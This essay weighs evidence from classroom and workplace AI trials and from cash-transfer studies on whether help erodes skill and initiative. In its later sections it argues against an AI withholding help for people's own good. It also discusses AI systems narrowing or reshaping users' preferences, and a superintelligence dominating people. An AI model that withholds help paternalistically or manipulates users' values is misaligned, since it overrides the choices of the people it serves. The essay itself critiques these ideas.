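The largest classroom trial took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions covering about 15% of the term's work. Some practised with GPT Base, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their notes and textbooks.

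An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that during practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. The researchers then took the AI away and tested everyone. Students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, so a student who would otherwise have got 60 marks would get about 50. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) concludes that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

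The Turkish students were reviewing material from their own maths course, which they presumably cared about more than Liu's participants cared about fractions. That makes the trial better evidence that having an AI do the exercises harms learning. But it didn't measure persistence, and these students probably missed the chance to master a topic rather than losing a skill they already had.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found much the same among programmers in a small randomized trial published in early 2026. Participants were randomly assigned to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without access to an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored about 50% and those without it about 67%. The assistant didn't save them a significant amount of time on average.

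Experienced doctors are a different case, because they already have the skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it, and in about 22% a few months afterwards. If using the AI caused the fall, doctors missed precancerous growths in about six more of every 100 patients they examined without it.

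This is some of the only evidence that AI help can reduce a professional's established skill, and it fits *Managing the Human Fallback*, in which the worker loses skill because the AI is usually there. But Budzyń's study was observational, so the patients in the later months may have been healthier, or the doctors busier, and either would lower the number of growths found.

Ordinary academic records are even harder to interpret. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), researchers compared students' marks on assignments, where they could use AI, with their marks in supervised exams, where they couldn't. Students did far better on the assignments, but exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the researchers couldn't say how much of the gap came from AI.

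Few experiments have tested people beyond a single session. André Barcaui had 120 undergraduates study a topic, half of them with ChatGPT, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got about 58% of the answers right, compared with 69% for the others. So the loss can last for weeks when people are learning something new. Neither this trial nor the 2026 trials can show what years of daily use would do.

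### Help that leaves the work to the learner

Because GPT Tutor was randomly assigned, it is the best example of help that avoided most of the harm. A student stuck on an equation can copy the solution from GPT Base, whereas GPT Tutor would suggest that she get the unknown on one side, and she would still have to do it. In the exam without AI, students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had used textbooks, but the hints improved students' own ability much less than the practice scores would suggest.

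The other evidence on hints is consistent with this but weaker. In Liu's second experiment, people who used the chatbot for hints did about as well on their own as people who didn't have it. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those who asked the AI to explain ideas learned more than those who had it write the code. But in both studies people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints or explanations may have been more curious and would have learned more with any tool.

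Another possibility is to let people try first and help them afterwards. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked people to write essays over several sessions, some with ChatGPT and some without any tools. In the last session, 18 of the participants swapped. Those who had written unaided and then got ChatGPT remembered their essays better than those who had relied on ChatGPT and then wrote alone. There were only about nine people on each side, so this is little more than a reason to run a bigger trial.

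These results fit the argument in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that what matters is whether learners still do the work. Liu and colleagues want developers to go further and train assistants to care about what people can do without them. They point to mentors, who know when not to help. GPT Tutor's approach is a milder form of restraint than withholding aid, since the tutor was available throughout every practice session and only changed what it offered.

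### Losing a skill you no longer need

A skill contributes to agency only if it serves some goal the person has or might come to have. Most city dwellers can't milk a cow, but it would be odd to say that they have less agency than their great-grandparents. Baltes made a similar point about old age. An old man who finds bending down exhausting may let a carer tie his shoes to save his strength for a walk in the park, so depending on the carer helps him get out more.

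Liu and colleagues reply that skills build on one another. A child who leaves fractions to a calculator and never understands them will struggle with algebra, and then with any career that needs it. She can't weigh this loss in advance, because she doesn't yet know what she might want to do. This is a strong argument for protecting children's practice, but it applies less well to Liu's participants, who were adults and had presumably learned fractions years before.

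People also need some skills to judge the help they get. Someone who can't cook can still recognise a bad cook by tasting the food, but someone who can't follow an argument can't check an AI's summary of a contract, and may sign something he would have refused. Losing reading comprehension is therefore more worrying than losing long division. The colonoscopies raise a related problem, since patients need a doctor who can manage when the machine is off. Losing a skill like this matters less if the help is always available, though people then have more to fear from whoever controls it.

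Persistence matters for almost any goal, so if AI made people less willing to struggle with anything difficult, it would damage their agency even if every skill it replaced were useless. But Liu's team measured persistence only on the kind of problem the AI had just been solving, and only within minutes of removing the AI. They didn't test whether people who had used the chatbot also gave up sooner on unrelated tasks, such as a crossword or a dispute with a landlord.

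Deciding for people which skills they should keep also has a drawback. *The Double Edged Sword*, an essay on paternalism towards old people, warns that protecting them from risk may deny them the chance to shape a challenging life for themselves. A carer who refuses to tie an old man's shoes, so that he keeps in practice, is also making a decision that he could make himself. In Liu's second experiment, 61% of the people with a chatbot used it mainly to get answers, though they could have asked for hints. They were paid $3.40 either way, so this is weak evidence of what they would choose for a skill they wanted to have.

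## From these studies to a far more capable helper

An AI that refused to help people for their own good would be acting on a prediction about how they respond to help. For the refusal to make sense, four premises would have to be true:

1. Unconditional help lowers people's initiative.
2. The loss is large and lasting.
3. The loss does more harm than the help would prevent.
4. No other form of help avoids the loss.

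The second premise matters most when the help is worth a great deal, since a small loss could outweigh only a trivial benefit.

### The four premises against the evidence

Whether help lowers initiative depends on the kind of help and on who gets it. Cash didn't reduce work on average in low- and middle-income countries, and Kenyans promised twelve years of payments opened more shops. In the United States, people who got $1,000 a month were about four percentage points less likely to have a job, but they took more interest in starting businesses. The evidence of people trying less is better for chatbots than for cash. Liu's participants skipped more problems after using a chatbot, though in the most careful of the three experiments the difference could easily be due to chance.

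There is little sign that unconditional cash does large and lasting damage. Nine years later, Ugandans who won grants were doing about as well as those who didn't, and the employment gap in the American trial shrank once the payments stopped. Effects lasted for decades in the Seattle and Denver experiments, and Norwegian disability insurance affected claimants' children, but in both cases people could lose benefits by earning more. It is unclear whether help that does the task itself causes lasting harm. One trial found that students who studied with ChatGPT were still behind 45 days later, but nobody has yet followed people through years of daily use.

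The claim that lost independence outweighs the harm that help prevents fails badly when help keeps people alive. Suppose 1,000 families in a poor district are each expecting a baby, and 40 of the babies would normally die in their first year. If grants cut infant deaths by 48%, as they did in Siaya, about 19 of those babies survive. Suppose the grants also lead one adult in every 25 families to stop working, which is the effect found in the United States and probably too pessimistic for Kenya. Forty adults would stop working, so a helper who withheld the grants would be treating about two people's jobs as worth more than a baby's life. With a student's fractions homework, the harm from dependency could easily be greater than the benefit of help.

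Some forms of help avoid most of the loss. Students whose chatbot gave hints did about as well in the exam as students who studied with textbooks, and care home residents did more for themselves once staff supported them in doing so. But nobody has tried these approaches with help that meets every need.

| Premise | Unconditional money | Help that does the task | Help that meets every need |
|---|---|---|---|
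| It lowers initiative | Not on average in poorer countries; in richer ones, people work a little less | Yes, in some short experiments | Untested |
| The loss is large and lasting | Little sign of it | Unknown beyond a few weeks | Untested |
| The loss outweighs the harm prevented | False where money saves lives | Plausible for schoolwork | Almost certainly false for cures, unclear for the rest |
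| No form of help avoids it | False for very poor people | Mostly false, since hints help | Untested |

### When help is complete, permanent and reliable

The last column of the table is the one that matters for a superintelligent helper. Almost everyone in the trials still had to earn part of their living, and most knew when the payments would end. They also lived among people who went to work.

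Extending these estimates to complete help gives widely different answers. If $1,500 a year for life is worth about $35,000 to an Alaskan in her forties, then $50,000 a year is worth about $1.17 million. If work falls in proportion to the money, the share of people with work would drop by about 16 percentage points based on the Swedish lottery estimate and 43 based on the American one. In Massachusetts, the share of people with earnings fell by 25 points more among big lottery winners than among small winners. That is between the two estimates, but the big winners received far more than $50,000 a year and many were close to retirement. Work also may not fall in proportion to the money, because people with very large prizes cut their earnings by much less per dollar.

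Even a precise estimate would describe an economy in which an hour's work still earns something. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, doubts in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that this will last. Economists often argue that people would keep some work even if AI were better at everything, because each side could specialise in what it does relatively well. Amodei replies that if AIs are thousands of times more productive, even tiny costs of dealing with a person could make hiring one not worthwhile, and wages could be very low. In such a world, a fall in employment would not show whether people had lost initiative.

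Researchers would have to look at how people spent their days, and the existing evidence on this is mixed. Americans given $1,000 a month spent most of their extra time on leisure and did not spend more time on improving themselves. The Kenyans who were promised long-term payments saved more and planned further ahead, but they could open shops, and a village shop would have no customers if an AI supplied everything.

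Losing a skill matters less if the help almost never fails, but even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. If the AI had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, a child born today would have about a 50% chance of seeing it break down before she turned 70, and by then few people might remember how to farm.

The mild results of the trials therefore can't settle whether an AI should help freely or hold back, because the effects of a little help don't show whether people would do well or badly with far more. We can't assume that complete help would have the same small effect as $1,000 a month, or that a four-point fall in employment is the start of a larger decline.

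An AI could learn more by starting with partial help and watching what happened. It would make sense to begin where delay would do the most harm, because a person who dies of malaria while the AI waits can't be compensated later, whereas people who become lazy may recover. A loss of skill that lasted several generations might be harder to reverse. But if people knew that the AI gave less to anyone who slackened, the help would no longer be unconditional, and they would have a reason to look busy.

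### Ways to help without taking over

The main advantage of flat grants is that people keep whatever they earn on top, but how much that matters depends on wages. At $20 an hour, someone with a flat grant who works an extra eight-hour day gains $160. If AI drives the wage down to 50 cents, the same day brings in $4, and keeping all of it gives little reason to work.

Yudkowsky's remedy, stable background rules, seems best suited to disease and accidents. Abolishing malaria, for example, would take away no skill that people need for anything else, though doctors who treat it would have to find other work. Even so, predictable help may not make people feel in charge of their lives, and the Kenyans with the twelve-year promise felt less in charge of theirs.

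Hints work for people who want to learn, but they are a nuisance to everyone else. If a plumber needs an invoice translated by noon, an AI that asks him to guess what a word means is withholding help.

The AI could ask people which they want. Someone learning Spanish might tell it not to translate anything until she has tried twice, then cancel the instruction when she has to speak to a Spanish doctor. This would let her protect her skills without anyone else deciding that she should. The Liberian trial in which couples chose their priorities before getting cash gives some support to letting recipients set the terms, though their choices were about spending.

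There are at least two problems with relying on people's choices. One is competition. A student who writes her own essays to keep her skills may get worse marks than classmates who have an AI write theirs, unless the whole class agrees to the same rule. Some rules would therefore have to come from a school, a profession or a parliament.

The other is that an AI can change what people want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that even an honest AI that does exactly what people intend could leave them with less control. A system that tries to satisfy preferences can succeed by meeting them or by making them easier to meet. For example, if an AI recommends the same three restaurants until a man stops thinking of any others, it will predict his wishes perfectly, but he will be choosing from fewer options.

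Mitelut and his co-authors illustrate this with simulated people who learn from rewards and get recommendations from an AI. When the AI could affect their values, those values changed drastically, even when its influence was only a tenth or a hundredth as strong as the other influences. The simulations show that this could happen under the researchers' assumptions, not that chatbots are doing it to anyone. The researchers suggest hard-coding limits on how far an AI may influence people's values, and making the preservation of agency a separate goal from satisfying wishes. They also want AI systems, rather than the people themselves, to take on more of the job of judging whether agency is at risk, which brings back the problem that letting people choose was meant to avoid.

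### What AI companies say about reliance

Two of the largest developers have published policies on how much their assistants should let people rely on them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026 and used to train its models, accepts forms of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just supply it, but the situation is different if the person has said they want to get better at programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

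The document treats unhelpfulness as a drawback that is only sometimes worth accepting, and it warns against paternalism and moralising. This is close to letting recipients set the terms, but the AI has to guess what they would say if they thought about it, and that guess is hard to check. Most participants in Liu's study who had a chatbot used it mainly to get answers, and nobody knows how many would have endorsed that on reflection.

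OpenAI makes a similar commitment in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI also tests whether ChatGPT reinforces "emotional reliance", an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. This definition wouldn't cover a cheerful student with plenty of friends who has a chatbot do all her maths, although the classroom trials suggest that she is losing a skill.

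Both policies are statements of intent. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the document, and that Claude is central to its commercial success. A company that sells access to an assistant earns more when people use it more, so outside researchers would need to measure what users can do without the assistant before anyone could say such policies work.

### What AI leaders say about basic income

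Sam Altman helped to fund the OpenResearch trial, but he has since become less enthusiastic about basic income. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* (2026) reports that he now thinks cash alone won't deal with the inequality and concentration of wealth that AI may bring. Weeks's newsletter article *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as saying that a fixed payment "does not get at what we’re really going to need". He would prefer some form of collective ownership, perhaps of company shares or computing power.

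Altman's stated objection is about who owns the wealth, and he doesn't claim that cash makes people idle. Weeks worries that if private companies design and run the scheme, people may come to depend on those companies instead of having rights as citizens. She argues that real redistribution therefore needs public legislation and progressive taxes.

Amodei has moved towards income support, though mainly as a last resort. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a large share of workers will probably need long-term support. He mentioned universal basic income and universal capital accounts, which would give people assets to own. His company's economic framework, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes different measures for three levels of unemployment:

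| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, wage insurance, wider access to capital accounts |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment insurance, help for particular industries, relief for basic needs |
| Unprecedented | New taxes to replace incomes, possibly through basic income or shared ownership |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who move to a worse-paid job. It resembles Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, which got many long-term claimants into full-time work until the subsidies ran out. Wage insurance is useless once there are no jobs to move to. The framework also states that "there is dignity in work" and that financial support is necessary but insufficient. Anthropic has promised $200 million for research, including trials of public policies, but a trial can't easily reproduce an economy in which human work no longer matters.

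In his January essay, Amodei worries that people could lose their agency by being "puppeted" by an AI that watches their every move and tells them what to do and say. He thinks they might have good lives, but without freedom or pride in what they had done. A monthly payment doesn't control people in this way. He also worries that democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people, and that they could lose their influence when it no longer does. A generous income wouldn't restore that influence, since whoever controlled the payments could threaten to stop them.

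### Sparrow: the pets of a kind owner

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even the luckiest pets are not free. His objection would stand even if every trial had found that help makes people more enterprising.

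Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Having this power is enough for domination, so a wife whose husband could legally lock her in the house isn't free, even if he is too fond of her to do it.

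Sparrow argues that a friendly AI doesn't escape this charge by interfering only for people's good. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only if those under it can contest its decisions and, in the end, stop them. Citizens can overthrow a government, but writers on superintelligence mostly assume that it could outwit any human attempt to limit it, so people could complain to it but not stop it. For the same reason, he isn't satisfied by an AI that merely carries out what people decide.

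It also would not be enough for the AI to be certain never to want to harm anyone, because it still could if it wanted to. It would have to be unable to act against people's interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and points out that an AI with fixed motives might be stuck with a mistaken idea of those interests. He admits that this pushes ordinary intuitions about freedom to their limits. One might ask what people would gain in practice from an AI that cannot harm them rather than one that is certain never to.

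Sparrow's argument doesn't support withholding help. An AI that could cure malaria but decided not to, for our own good, would have as much power over us as one that cured it, so we would be no freer and more of us would be ill. He concludes that people should reconsider researching AI at all if it may lead to superintelligence. He does allow that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though the benefits would have to be spectacular. So even on his view freedom can be traded for other things, but he doesn't say how much benefit would justify a given loss of freedom.

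Some of his predictions could be tested. He expects people to pander to a powerful AI and to find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it will react. He also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. The test works only if people usually have an accurate sense of where they stand. Mitelut and his co-authors think people can still feel in control after they have lost it. If so, people might pass the test while an AI ran their lives.

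### Bostrom: purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" where everything has gone right and people don't need to make an effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in his review of the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, but a woman without a job can still go running to get fit or take lessons to learn Spanish. In deep redundancy, tiny robots exercise her muscles while she sleeps and an AI edits the Spanish into her brain, so even improving herself takes no effort.

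Bostrom thinks that a good culture of leisure, with education in things like art, sport, nature and conversation, could solve the shallow problem. He offers two main consolations for the deep problem. Abundant pleasure and beauty could make up for some lost meaning, and an AI could design engaging challenges for people, which he calls artificial purpose. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which deep redundancy would rule out, but Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough.

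Hammerton finds the discussion effective but inconclusive. Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning or systematically defend his account of meaning against its rivals. A reader who agrees with Metz could accept every prediction in the book and still think such lives lacked something important.

Giving people artificial purpose does much less harm than leaving real problems unsolved so that they have something to do. If an AI let malaria continue so that doctors would have a calling, their patients would suffer. A designed challenge, such as a difficult climb or a long puzzle, needn't hurt anyone except perhaps the person who chose it.

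People already do plenty of things that machines do better. Amodei points out that some still devote their lives to chess, Go or mountaineering, and that others revere them for it. He thinks people can find purpose in projects they love once society stops tying self-worth to economic value. This is encouraging, but most climbers today also have people who need them for something. Surveys in a solved world could record whether people felt that their lives had a point, but not whether they were right.

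### Deciding that people need hardship

Even if the evidence had shown that complete help makes most people passive, an AI would still need a reason to overrule those who wanted the help and understood the risk. A man who enters a marathon has chosen to suffer for 26 miles, but if someone stole his car to make him run home, he would have every right to be angry, even if he got just as fit.

Comparing people to overhelped children makes withholding help look more natural than it is. Parents refuse to do a child's homework so that she can one day manage without them. Adults can never catch up with a superintelligence, so no amount of hardship would make them able to do without it. At most, hardship could keep them able to run their own affairs, and they could ask for that if they valued it. The people who suffered most, such as babies who die of malaria, would often gain nothing.

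Children's own choices are a poor guide, because children can't judge which skills they will want later. But someone other than the AI already makes those decisions for them. If a teacher wants a class to do fractions unaided, the AI can withhold the answers at her request.

People who haven't been born yet are harder to protect. If one generation accepts complete help and stops learning medicine, farming and engineering, the next may have only the AI to learn from and no realistic way to choose a different life. The AI could keep that choice open by teaching those skills to anyone who asked, without letting anyone go hungry to make them learn.
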